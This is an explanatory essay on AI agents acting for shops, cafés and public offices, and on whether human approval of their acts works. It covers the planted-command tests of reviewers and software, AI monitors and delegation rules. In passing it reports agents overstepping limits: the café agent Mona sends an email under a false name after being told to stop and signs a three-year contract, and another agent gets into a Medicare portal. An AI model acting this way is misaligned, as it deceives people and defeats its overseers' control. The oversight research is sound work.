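Protection from fraud is a shop's best reason to be wary of agents. An agent that holds passwords is an attractive target, and a customer may not know what the agent passes on. In November 2026 two Californians filed a proposed class action alleging that Comet sent Perplexity the full addresses of pages they visited after they had switched off access to their browsing history. No court has ruled on this, according to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*. In its case against Perplexity, Amazon had little proof of danger to its own store. According to Smith, only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon.

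Agents can also burden a seller's site with unwanted traffic. If a customer would open eight pages to compare shelves but her agent opens 400, 10,000 such customers generate four million page views instead of 80,000. A limit on pages per customer would solve most of that problem without turning anyone away.

The arguments against letting a seller refuse outside agents concern competition and choice. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, and Perplexity told the appeals court that the ban was meant to stifle rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. If a customer may use only the seller's assistant, she may doubt whether it will point her to a cheaper shop. American antitrust law seldom requires a company to deal with a rival, so she cannot count on the law to open the store to other agents. A small bookshop that refuses agents does her less harm,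 because she can easily buy the book elsewhere.

The Knight First Amendment Institute joined the American Civil Liberties Union in urging the appeals court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. The civil liberties groups had good reason, since a law that lets a website make using unwelcome software a crime would affect far more than shopping.

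People with disabilities may have the most to lose if sellers can refuse agents. Someone who cannot use a mouse, or who finds a long checkout confusing, can ask a relative to shop with their login, and Amazon is unlikely to notice. An agent can give the same help at any hour. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires businesses open to the public to make reasonable changes to their policies for disabled customers. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit applied the Act to Domino's website and app because they were connected to its restaurants. Courts disagree about whether it covers shops that are only online, and whether admitting an agent is a reasonable change seems to be undecided.

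An exception only for disabled customers would be a poor solution, because they would have to tell every shop about their disability. It would be better to admit any agent that identifies itself and stays within limits on traffic and spending. The shop could still exclude an agent that steals data or repeatedly cancels orders. Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is easier to defend than refusing all outside agents, even those that do so.

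### When the outside party is a public office

A public office has at least as much legal protection against intruders as a shop does. Smith explains that the federal hacking law originally covered only government computers and those with national security information or financial data. Officials also have a recent reason to be careful, because OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal.

But a government office cannot choose whom it serves. If Amazon turns away the potter's agent, she can buy shelves somewhere else, whereas a café that needs a permit for tables on a Stockholm street can get one only from the police. A shop may also refuse agents because it wants visitors to see its advertisements, a reason that a permit office doesn't have.

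Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act lets people have a suitable person represent them before a public office. The office can reject an unsuitable representative and ask the applicant to take part personally. Software is not a person, so an AI agent has no right of its own to appear. The applicant still has a right to have the case handled, and a ban on agents should not take away that right from someone who cannot fill in a form without help.

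Whether a government office can reasonably refuse an agent depends on the agent's task. The office has no good reason to reject a form because an agent prepared it, just as it has none to reject a form because an accountant did. It may control how agents submit forms, for example by requiring signed requests or blocking an agent that floods the service. If a person must vouch for the contents, the office may insist on that person's electronic identity and signature.

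To keep agents from lengthening the queue, an office could allow each applicant only one open application for the same site.

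## Whether human approval works

A permit office can let AI agents prepare forms but require a person to sign them. Many rules for AI agents also require approval, meaning that a person must decide to allow a particular act before the agent carries it out. The approver is supposed to stop mistakes and answer for any that get through. Most evidence on how well people stop these mistakes comes from programmers, who have used agents heavily and whose tools record each approval.

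### How people supervise agents at work

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked most users for approval by default before each edit or command. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models.

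Users can let Claude Code approve everything automatically. Resilient Cyber's newsletter *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites a study in which people with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent. A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.

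These two trends are compatible, because someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. The counts alone can't show how often an interruption prevented a mistake. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the Greek Courier's reprint of the study, also cautions that manual approval was the default, so some of the change may come from users who had always wanted to give the agent more independence and had now found the setting.

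In June 2026 Anthropic published a further analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. People made most decisions about what to do, and the agent made most decisions about how to do it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a similar pattern in approvals. Users accepted 97 percent of requests to carry out a single step but rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans.

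A 97 percent approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98 percent of steps if 2 percent were wrong. To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, somebody has to show them a request they should refuse.

### What reviewers miss

Anthropic tested human approval with 1,053 paid testers who worked on programming tasks in a test environment. They knew that the company was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

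Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which software checks each step and blocks risky ones. It blocked 937, or 89 percent. The published totals are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Software blocked the command | Software allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the software alone. A second check adds little when it mostly catches the same commands as the first.

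The company published the experiment to support its decision to make auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also not risking their own code, and a programmer who was might read more carefully. The potter might find "pay $4,000 to a new supplier" easier to judge than a line of code. The exact percentage may not apply to her, but the decline during a session is a reason for concern for anyone who approves requests all day.

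Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approved steps by hand may have had riskier work. The comparison also relied on an AI model to grade the harm.

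Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily, affects even experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right assessment about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent, so experience reduced the bias but did not remove it.

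Advice can also make good reviewers miss what they would have seen alone. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. It also describes an experiment in which researchers changed the asking prices in property listings. The prices influenced estate agents' valuations as much as students', but the agents largely denied it. A company therefore learns little by asking its reviewers whether advice influences them.

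Experiments do not always find that people defer more to software than to other people. In three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants, participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2023). This is only partly reassuring. A manager may also approve a trusted colleague's work without checking it, and an AI agent may submit hundreds of requests in a day, which a colleague rarely does.

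In a trial reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin), professional analysts choosing between two defensible options mostly chose the one their AI agent favoured, even though the agent's preference had been assigned at random. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites the trial as a reason to doubt that formal authorisation guarantees that a human made the decision.

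They also cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who in 1997 distinguished formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). A boss who knows much less than a subordinate may keep the right to decide and still accept nearly every proposal. If the potter's agent has read 60 leases and shows her one, she has formal authority over the lease, but the agent has already made most of the choice.

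### A thousand acts a week

Suppose the potter's business has grown and her agent now takes 1,000 actions a week. Of these, 20 are wrong, and five of the 20 are costly, such as a payment to a fraudster. All figures in this example are invented.

The reviewer can spend half a minute on every act, or she can spend ten minutes on each of 50 acts that software selects. Either option takes a little over eight hours. The half-minute check catches 30 percent of the errors in the acts she reviews, and the ten-minute check catches 80 percent.

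| Check | Costly errors among the acts checked | Caught, on average | Passed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried, all 1,000 acts | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Careful, 50 acts that include all five | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Careful, 50 acts that include two of the five | 2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Careful, 50 acts chosen at random | 0.25 on average | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Careful, 50 acts that include none of the five | 0 | 0 | 5 |

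If the selection includes all five costly errors, the potter stops an average of 80 percent of them in the same eight hours, instead of 30 percent. If it includes none, all five pass, and a hurried check would have been better. When the 50 acts include *k* of the costly errors, an average of 5 − 0.8*k* pass. The careful check therefore beats the hurried one only if the rule for picking acts selects at least two of the five.

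The careful check also misses the 15 minor errors among the 950 acts that nobody reads, of which the hurried check would catch 4.5 on average. The potter can tolerate minor errors, such as an order for a few extra candles. The hurried check may be worse than it looks in the table, where the figures are based on her being as alert for the last act as for the first. If her catch rate fell to 5 percent, as the testers' did, 4.75 costly errors would pass.

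Anthropic's safety staff have a much harder time selecting what to review. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI monitors on the company's most-used internal platform flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and that people read about 50 of them. Other software filters and summarises the records first. If that software misses the same things as the agents it checks, reading the 50 records carefully will not reveal what it missed.

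One way to detect such a gap is to plant errors. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto the X-ray screens of airport staff, and clinical laboratories must test samples whose results the examiners already know. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to do the same with flawed code and proposals, and to report how many get past both the monitoring software and the people. They found no published test of this kind for the staff who review what the software flags. Several of them work at Apollo Research, which sells a related service, the testing of AI monitors, but the proposal is still sensible.

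The potter could run a small version of the test. She could ask her accountant to slip an invoice with false bank details into the week's requests, on a system that cannot pay it. If the software doesn't select the invoice for her review, the rule needs changing. If the software selects it and she approves it, she needs fewer requests or better information. The test may overstate how carefully she usually checks, since people look harder when they suspect a test.

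### When the human takes the blame

An assistant hired by the potter to do the approving will let some errors pass too, with his name on each of them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how a person in this position may absorb the blame for an automated system he has little control over, protecting the system and its makers as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 Air France crash, in which the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and pilots with little practice flying by hand at high altitude lost control. Public attention focused on their mistakes, although automation had reduced their chances to practise.

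Later research supports part of the argument. Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), asked people about imaginary accidents in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. If only one had made an error, people blamed that one more, but if both had, they blamed the machine less than the human.

Courts and prosecutors have not been consistent about whether to hold the company or an individual responsible when an automated system causes harm. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was looking at her phone. Federal investigators also criticised Uber for poor supervision and for failing to guard against inattention. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But in 2025 a Florida jury assigned a third of the fault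 for a fatal Tesla crash to the manufacturer and the rest to the driver. In the Air Canada chatbot case, the airline paid and no employee took the blame.

The Uber driver had a real opportunity to brake, which a person in Elish's crumple zone lacks. An assistant who has half a minute to review each of 1,000 acts has much less control than the driver did. If he approves a payment to a fraudster, his employer can dismiss him and leave the agent and the workload in place, but it would be fairer to ask first who gave him so little time.

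### When oversight makes a bad system acceptable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what such policies ask of them. The policies then do further harm by making flawed systems look legitimate. An office that could not otherwise defend an inaccurate algorithm may point to the official who signs each result.

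Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. It would have to do both before the public and its representatives considered whether to allow the algorithm.

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre later tested oversight with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one that did not. This supports Green's first claim, since the human check did not remove the discrimination. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because it depends on what an office would have done if it could not have added a reviewer.

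The testers' results don't show that all oversight fails, either. Software reviewed the commands far better than the testers did, but people still had to decide what it should block. Green's argument is strongest against a rule that adds a signature and changes nothing else.

### Approval still fixes who answers

A defender of approval can accept all of this evidence and still want the signature, because it provides an accountable human even if that person catches few errors. When a taxpayer signs a return that an agent prepared, the tax office knows whom to question, and she cannot say that nobody told her about the return, even though the office doesn't assume that she has checked every sum.

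People may also read more carefully when they expect to have to answer for their decisions. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students carry out a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Those who expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors. This was a laboratory task, and accountability would probably help less after someone has already reviewed hundreds of requests that week.

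As with a loan guarantee, human approval works best when the person who signs can also change the agent's settings. The potter can change them, but her assistant may not be able to. If he signs, a supplier knows whom to telephone, but making him bear the loss could mean blaming him for something he had little power to control, which is the problem Elish describes.

An agent's order usually binds the buyer even if nobody approved it, so a named approver adds little when the agent buys a box of candles.

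### What a real approval requires

Human approval works only if the reviewer has information, time, competence and the power to refuse, and if others have proof that a person acted. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, covers some of these requirements, but it applies only to high-risk systems, not to an agent that just orders shelves. Article 26 adds duties for organizations that use high-risk systems.

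| Condition | In practice | The EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The reviewer sees the act itself and the evidence for it, as well as the agent's summary | People must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, and to interpret its output |
| Time | The number of requests leaves enough minutes for each one | No minimum, though reviewers must have the "necessary support" |
| Competence | The reviewer knows enough to recognise a bad proposal | Reviewers must have competence and training, and systems must let them stay aware of automation bias |
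| Power to refuse | A refusal stops the act, and the reviewer is not punished for it | Reviewers must have authority, and must be able to override the output or stop the system |
| Proof that a person acted | A record links an identified person to this particular act | Usually none, except for remote biometric identification |

Article 14 mainly requires that people be able to oversee the system, in ways proportionate to its risks. As with automated loans, a person generally doesn't have to approve each action, and the article doesn't specify what share of errors reviewers must catch. A provider could supply a clear screen, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and the reviewer might still catch only one error in seven.

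The exception in the last row covers systems that identify people at a distance, such as through a station camera. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The system's logs must identify those people. This rule comes much closer to real approval than the general rule, but two people are a strong check only if they don't make the same mistakes.

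A person's power to refuse also depends on how quickly they can act. In an OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. An agent that acts first and faces review afterwards can keep acting during such a delay, unlike one that must wait for approval.

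An agent may have access to the account that approves its requests, so proving that a person was present has become a technical problem. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, which is a proposal for a technical standard. According to one by Zagarella, records of agents' actions usually begin with a key, an account or a software identity, and no standard element shows that an identified, living person was behind the action. The draft would add a signed statement that such a person, or a required number of people from a group, had passed a biometric check.

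Verifiable Intent, a scheme from Mastercard and Google, resembles the payment mandates in AP2. According to the FIDO Alliance, it links the buyer's verified identity, her instructions and the resulting transaction in one record, and she must pass a biometric check, such as a fingerprint scan, before the agent can buy anything.

If someone uses a fingerprint on Monday to approve a vague instruction, that fingerprint is weak evidence that they approved a particular purchase on Friday. Gervais (2026), in *What proof of human presence must mean*, therefore wants verification to establish that a human is present and to link a deliberate approval to specific actions. Even then, a fingerprint doesn't show that the person read what they were approving. The potter can touch the sensor for a $4,000 payment while she is looking at a customer.

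A better request would make her do something that requires the missing knowledge. For tables on the pavement, the form could leave the width blank and ask who measured it and when. The agent could still suggest a number, but she would have to measure the width or knowingly sign a false statement that she had measured it.

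## Proposed rules for dividing decisions between agents and humans

A café owner who can measure the pavement before signing one form cannot check hundreds of requests a week that carefully, so somebody has to decide beforehand which acts the agent must bring to her. In 2026, several groups of researchers and the government of Singapore published rules for deciding this.

The Stockholm café's electricity contract shows how these rules differ. Mona, the café's AI agent, signed it for three years, according to Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager*. The comparison here assumes that the price was fixed, although this is unclear. In AP's summary, Mona's instructions left operational details to the agent and mentioned neither a spending limit nor how long the café would stay open.

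Skellefteå Kraft, a Swedish supplier with no known connection to the café, sets out the terms of such a contract in its *Summary of contractual terms and conditions for businesses* (2025). A company that wants a fixed price chooses a lock-in period of one, two or three years. The supplier communicates mainly by email, and the customer must provide a working email address. At the café, that would probably be the mailbox Mona reads.

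A fixed price protects the café against higher electricity prices, but the café gives up the chance of cheaper electricity. The value of three years of protection depends on how long the café will exist, and Andon Labs can end its experiment at any time. Mona could compare the offers, but only Andon Labs knew how long it planned to keep the café open.

### Criteria for handing over a task

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, treat delegation as more than dividing up work. Whoever delegates a task also has to settle who gets the authority to do it, who is responsible for it and who must account for the result. The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, list 11 characteristics of a task that should affect these decisions. Seven of them matter for the electricity contract:

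| Characteristic | The electricity contract |
|---|---|
| Complexity | Low, since comparing a few offers takes only a few steps |
| Criticality | Moderate, because a bad price would hurt the café but probably not close it |
| Uncertainty | High, because nobody knows what electricity will cost in three years |
| Duration | Minutes to sign |
| Verifiability | Mixed: anyone can compare today's offers, but only time will show whether fixing the price was wise |
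| Reversibility | Low until the lock-in period ends |
| Contextuality | High, because the choice depends on the owner's plans |

The other four are cost, resources, constraints and subjectivity. Duration measures how long the task takes, so a three-year contract that an agent can accept in two minutes counts as short. The rule has to cover such a contract through its low reversibility instead.

For tasks that are hard to reverse, Tomašev and colleagues want stricter "liability firebreaks". A firebreak is a point in a chain of delegation where either somebody accepts liability for what follows or the decision goes back to a human. Mona has nothing to pay with, so the firebreak would have to be at Andon Labs. Without one, if Mona gave the job to another agent, which then gave it to a third, each might pass on the request without anyone considering whether the café needs a three-year contract.

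They also want a steeper "authority gradient" for such tasks. The term comes from aviation, where a large difference in rank can stop a junior pilot from pointing out the captain's mistake. They warn that AI models may likewise tend not to challenge a request. A strict hierarchy restricts what an agent may do, but may also make it less likely to object to a bad instruction. Andon Labs, for example, would want Mona to ask whether the café will still be open in three years.

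Ordinary safety training would not make an agent ask this. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without much thought. For current models, that zone includes nearly everything their safety filters allow. An electricity contract is lawful, so it would not trigger a refusal.

They also point out that checking an agent's work on important tasks may cost more than having a human do them. That seems likely for the café, which needs an electricity contract only about once every three years. A person could choose one in less time than it would take to test whether Mona can.

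The criteria leave a lot to judgment because they have no weights and no score at which a human must decide. Under them, the contract would have needed strict control and somebody liable for it, but Andon Labs could still have let Mona sign it.

### Two documents and three levels of authority

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) make a more definite proposal in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*. They define the boundary as the set of decisions about what a system may do, under whose authority, with what oversight, and when control returns to a human. They think developers too often leave these decisions in prompts and software settings, where nobody reviews them, and propose recording them in two documents instead.

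The first is an Agency Justification Record, which a team completes before it builds anything. It asks whether the job needs an agent at all. A suitable job mostly meets six criteria:

1. Nobody can reliably fix the steps in advance.
2. The information is messy, such as letters and notes.
3. The job requires action in several systems.
4. Somebody can tell along the way whether the work is going well.
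5. The team can limit the possible harm.
6. The agent would beat a simpler method by a margin that the team states beforehand.

In the example of a hospital agent that prepares patients for discharge, the margin is at least 20 percent less delay, measured over 90 patients. This agent meets all six criteria. A code-review agent fails four, so the record recommends a simpler AI tool instead.

Running a café fits the first three criteria well, but choosing its electricity supplier does not, because the steps are always much the same: find out how much electricity the café uses, collect offers, compare them and decide. A team that completed the record for this task alone would probably conclude that it doesn't need an agent.

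Arora and colleagues also list conditions that rule out an agent no matter how many criteria the job meets. One is that the actions are irreversible or high-stakes. This condition makes sense only for acts that the agent could carry out alone. Otherwise it would rule out their own hospital agent, since sending a patient home too early can be fatal. They accept that agent because a clinician has to sign the discharge.

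The second document, the Agentic Delegation Policy, sets the terms for an agent that has passed the first stage. It sorts the agent's actions into three tiers: autonomous actions, which the agent may take without review; advisory actions, which it may propose but a human must approve; and prohibited actions, which it may never take. The electricity contract would most naturally be advisory. Mona would collect the offers and recommend one, and a person at Andon Labs would accept or reject it.

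The policy also covers the agent's purpose, memory, coordination, testing and later changes. At the café, Mona forgot old orders, so a memory policy should have specified which records the agent had to keep and consult. Andon Labs also replaced the model behind Mona after the café opened. The policy would have required the company to test again whether the agent respected the limits of each tier, because one model's good behaviour is weak evidence that another will behave well.

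### The delegation envelope

Tiers work well if somebody has listed every kind of action in advance. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a general test that an agent's software could apply to each act. They call the set of acts that pass a delegation envelope. An act *a* belongs to the envelope *D* only if it passes four tests:

*D* = { *a* : σ(*a*) and ε(*a*) and π(*a*) and ι(*a*) }

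- σ, the test of meaning: the act is what the principal asked for. Does "set up the café" include a commitment for three years?
- ε, the test of evidence: the agent relied on current and permitted sources, such as this week's prices.
- π, the test of procedure: the agent followed the required steps, such as getting three offers.
- ι, the test of institutional authority: the principal has allowed this agent to do this.

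A failed test still counts even if the result is good. If Mona had found the cheapest electricity in Stockholm but had no authority to sign a three-year contract, the contract would still be outside the envelope. Armesto and Kolb call such failures "misclosure" and distinguish them from ordinary wrong answers. More thinking time may correct a wrong answer, but it cannot give the agent permission.

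Software often cannot be certain that an act passes, so there is a second version of the formula:

Pr[ σ(*a*) and ε(*a*) and π(*a*) and ι(*a*) ] ≥ α(*R*(*a*))

Here *R*(*a*) is the severity of the act and α is the minimum confidence required, which never falls as severity rises. Suppose Mona's software gives each of the four tests a 95 percent chance of holding, and the tests are independent. The probability that all four hold is then 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent, which may be enough for a bread order. If a three-year contract requires at least 99 percent, the software would need a probability of about 99.75 percent for each test, or it would have to ask.

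These probabilities come from AI models, which tend to be overconfident, as Tomašev and colleagues note. Tests that ordinary code can check are safer. In Armesto and Kolb's example, an agent that rebooks a business trip may act alone only if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the new fare is at most 200 higher. Even then, it may reserve the seat but not buy the ticket. Under a similar rule, Mona could accept any electricity contract that the café can leave within three months and send the others to a human.

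The envelope also includes a test for sequences of acts, because acts that are harmless separately may be harmful together. A company might let an employee prepare a payment or approve one, but not do both for the same payment. For the café, the test would have to stop an agent from getting around a limit on contract length by signing three consecutive one-year contracts on the same day.

The formula cannot show whether the limits themselves are sensible. If Andon Labs had authorised three-year contracts without thinking about when the café might close, Mona could have passed all four tests and still signed a bad contract.

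### Singapore's framework and the EU AI Act

Singapore announced its framework in Davos on January 22, 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from MDDI, the country's digital ministry. Companies may choose whether to follow it but remain legally accountable for their agents either way, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains.

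IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, revised its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework gives entering into a contract as an example of an act that may be hard to reverse, and it recommends checkpoints where a human must approve high-stakes or irreversible acts. A company that followed it would probably have made Mona ask before signing the café's three-year contract, but not before every small purchase, even though each purchase is also a contract.

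IMDA also distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how freely it decides what to do). Mona had a lot of both. Andon Labs could have reduced Mona's action-space by blocking it from accepting contracts, or its autonomy by giving it a procedure for choosing suppliers. Blocking is more reliable. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA prefers approval steps built into the system to instructions in a prompt, which an agent may bypass or forget.

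The EU AI Act would have required nothing for the electricity contract, since buying electricity for a café is not a high-risk use. Recruiting staff and assigning work on the basis of personal traits or behaviour are high-risk uses. Mona advertised jobs and held interviews, so it may come under the act's rules on human oversight once the postponed duties apply. The act's purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so it does not stop a company from making a bad deal with its own money.

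| Proposal | What it would have required for the electricity contract |
|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues | Strict controls and somebody clearly liable, but not necessarily a human decision |
| Arora and colleagues | A recommendation from Mona and a decision by a human, if the policy made such contracts advisory |
| Armesto and Kolb | A pass on all four tests with high confidence, or a question to a human |
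| IMDA | Probably human approval, because the contract is hard to reverse |
| EU AI Act | Nothing |

### When a review is worth its cost

None of these texts estimates the cost of asking a human. The guide for the plane ticket, which compared the cost of a question with the loss it could prevent, also works for the café. The figures in this example are invented.

Suppose the café uses 20,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. If Mona accepts a price one krona per kilowatt-hour above the best available offer, the café loses 20,000 kronor a year, or 60,000 kronor over the contract. An employee can review a proposal for 500 kronor. For now, assume that she catches every mistake.

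| | Electricity contract | Eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mistake | 5% | 5% |
| Loss from a mistake | 60,000 kronor | 400 kronor |
| Average loss without a review | 3,000 kronor | 20 kronor |
| Cost of a review | 500 kronor | 500 kronor |
| Ask a human? | Yes | No |

The 5 percent chance is an assumption, but the answers hardly depend on it. Reviewing the contract is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above 500/60,000, or about 0.8 percent. Reviewing the eggs is never worthwhile, even if Mona is certain to get them wrong, because the review costs more than the eggs.

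The quality of the review matters more. If the employee catches a share *q* of the mistakes, the review saves *q* × 3,000 kronor on average, so she has to catch at least one mistake in six to justify the 500 kronor her review costs. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and at that rate the review would save only 408 kronor. Asking the employee makes sense only if she can see the competing offers, which could help her catch many more mistakes.

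The same reasoning can set the minimum confidence α that Armesto and Kolb leave open. If failing any of the four tests would cost *L*, a review costs *c*, and the reviewer catches a share *q* of mistakes, the agent should act alone only when its chance of passing is at least 1 − *c*/(*q* × *L*). For the electricity contract, this threshold is about 99.2 percent if the reviewer catches every mistake and about 99.0 percent if she catches 80 percent of them. For the eggs, the threshold is below zero, so the agent may act alone however unsure it is.

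An average can also make a rare loss look smaller than it is. The average loss on this contract is 3,000 kronor, but the café will lose either nothing or 60,000, which is a fifth of its starting money and more than three times what it had left in June. An owner who could not survive such a loss should pay for the review even if the average were below 500 kronor.

### What the sum leaves out

The calculation counts only the café's own losses. A supplier that offers a fixed price may buy much of the electricity in advance. If the café closes and its company cannot pay, the supplier has to resell that electricity at whatever price it can get. The problem is clearer with emails to public offices, because a misleading email may cost the café nothing. The calculation would then never justify a review, even if an official spends a morning on the email. Willison's objection to the café was about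 people like that official, who never agreed to take part. A deployer should therefore count other people's losses as well as its own. Liability law encourages this only for losses the deployer expects to have to pay.

Losses from small decisions also add up. The Star's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026) reports that Mona ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for the tiny café. Suppose Mona places 40 small orders a week and loses an average of 20 kronor on each. No single order justifies a review, but the weekly loss is 800 kronor. A 500-krona check of the whole week's orders would be worthwhile if it prevented at least 62.5 percent of that loss.

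The orders are also not independent, so one fault can cause several losses. An agent with no record of Monday's napkin order may repeat it on Tuesday and Wednesday. Software can prevent most of these losses at almost no cost by keeping a running total and stopping any order that would take the café above, say, a month's supply.

Some duties belong to a person regardless of how the costs compare. A taxpayer cannot skip a 500-krona review of a return with an average error of 200 kronor and then declare that she has examined the return. Even a perfect form from Mona cannot replace the municipality's check on applicants for an alcohol licence.

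### Is a human in the loop a mirage?

Andon Labs disagrees with much of this. *Andon Labs*, the company's profile on the website of Y Combinator, one of its investors, claims that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." A human in the loop is a person who has to take part before a system can go ahead. The company wants to make autonomous organizations safe by other means, including AI control, a field that develops ways to stop an AI system from doing serious harm even if it tries to.

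There is a good argument for the claim, though the profile doesn't make it. Reviewers miss most planted errors, and companies save money whenever they remove a reviewer, so many companies will remove them. If they do, it is better to learn how agents fail while their mistakes affect only things like eggs and napkins, which is Andon Labs' stated purpose for the café. The company treats its present safeguards as temporary. According to Fortune, it added "For now" when it promised that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgment alone.

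The objection is that poor review of single acts does not show that human decisions are useless. Andon Labs' own businesses rely on several human decisions, including the San Francisco lease and the guaranteed wages. Mona sent a second email under a false name after a human had told it to stop, which supports the company's doubts about correcting an agent after it has acted. But putting a fixed line in the mail system would also have been a human decision, and it would have been more effective.

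Removing the human also removes the person who answers for the result. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) points out that an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the people who set up the system have decided who will be.

### Approving the rules and leaving the acts to the agent

A second position is that people should approve rules for an agent rather than its individual acts, because they are bad at approving hundreds of acts. Armesto and Kolb point out that institutions already delegate this way. A shop owner, for example, sets the prices, limits the discounts and lets her staff sell without authorising each sale.

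This uses a person's attention where it does the most good. Setting a three-month limit on contracts might take an owner an hour, and ordinary code can then apply it at any time of day. There is also a record of who chose the rule, so if the café is stuck with a bad contract that the rule allowed, Andon Labs knows whom to ask.

The main difficulty is that a rule covers only what its author thought of. A payment mandate with a price limit but no travel date would allow an agent to buy a ticket for the wrong day, and a limit on contract length would not stop it from signing a short contract at a ruinous price. Good employees fill such gaps with judgment. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) observes that an employee may have permission to do something and still hold back because the circumstances are unusual. A company cannot assume that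 an agent will do the same.

Rules also become outdated. Shajari would make an agent's authority depend on current evidence that the agent deserves it, up to a maximum set by the principal. If a market becomes much more volatile than the one in which a trading agent was tested, the agent's limits shrink automatically. They can grow again when conditions return to normal. Each change to the limits gets a new version number. If an order receives permission under version 41 and the limits shrink in version 42 while it waits in a queue, the system rejects the order when it reaches the front, and the agent has to request permission again.

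A change of model at the café could work the same way. When Andon Labs moved Mona from Gemini to GPT 5.5, the agent's authority to sign contracts would have lapsed until the new model passed the tests, without the owner having to remember to withdraw it. But someone would still have to list the changes that end the agent's authority, and the agent would keep that authority after any change missing from the list.

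This position works better for ordinary purchases than the other two. It also works for the electricity contract, because a rule can require a human decision for a few kinds of act. Its success depends on the rule's author knowing the business, and on somebody reviewing the acts the rule allowed as well as those it stopped.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people grow as users give up more control, and that nobody should build systems at the highest of five levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the highest, the system can write and run new code without limits set by a human.

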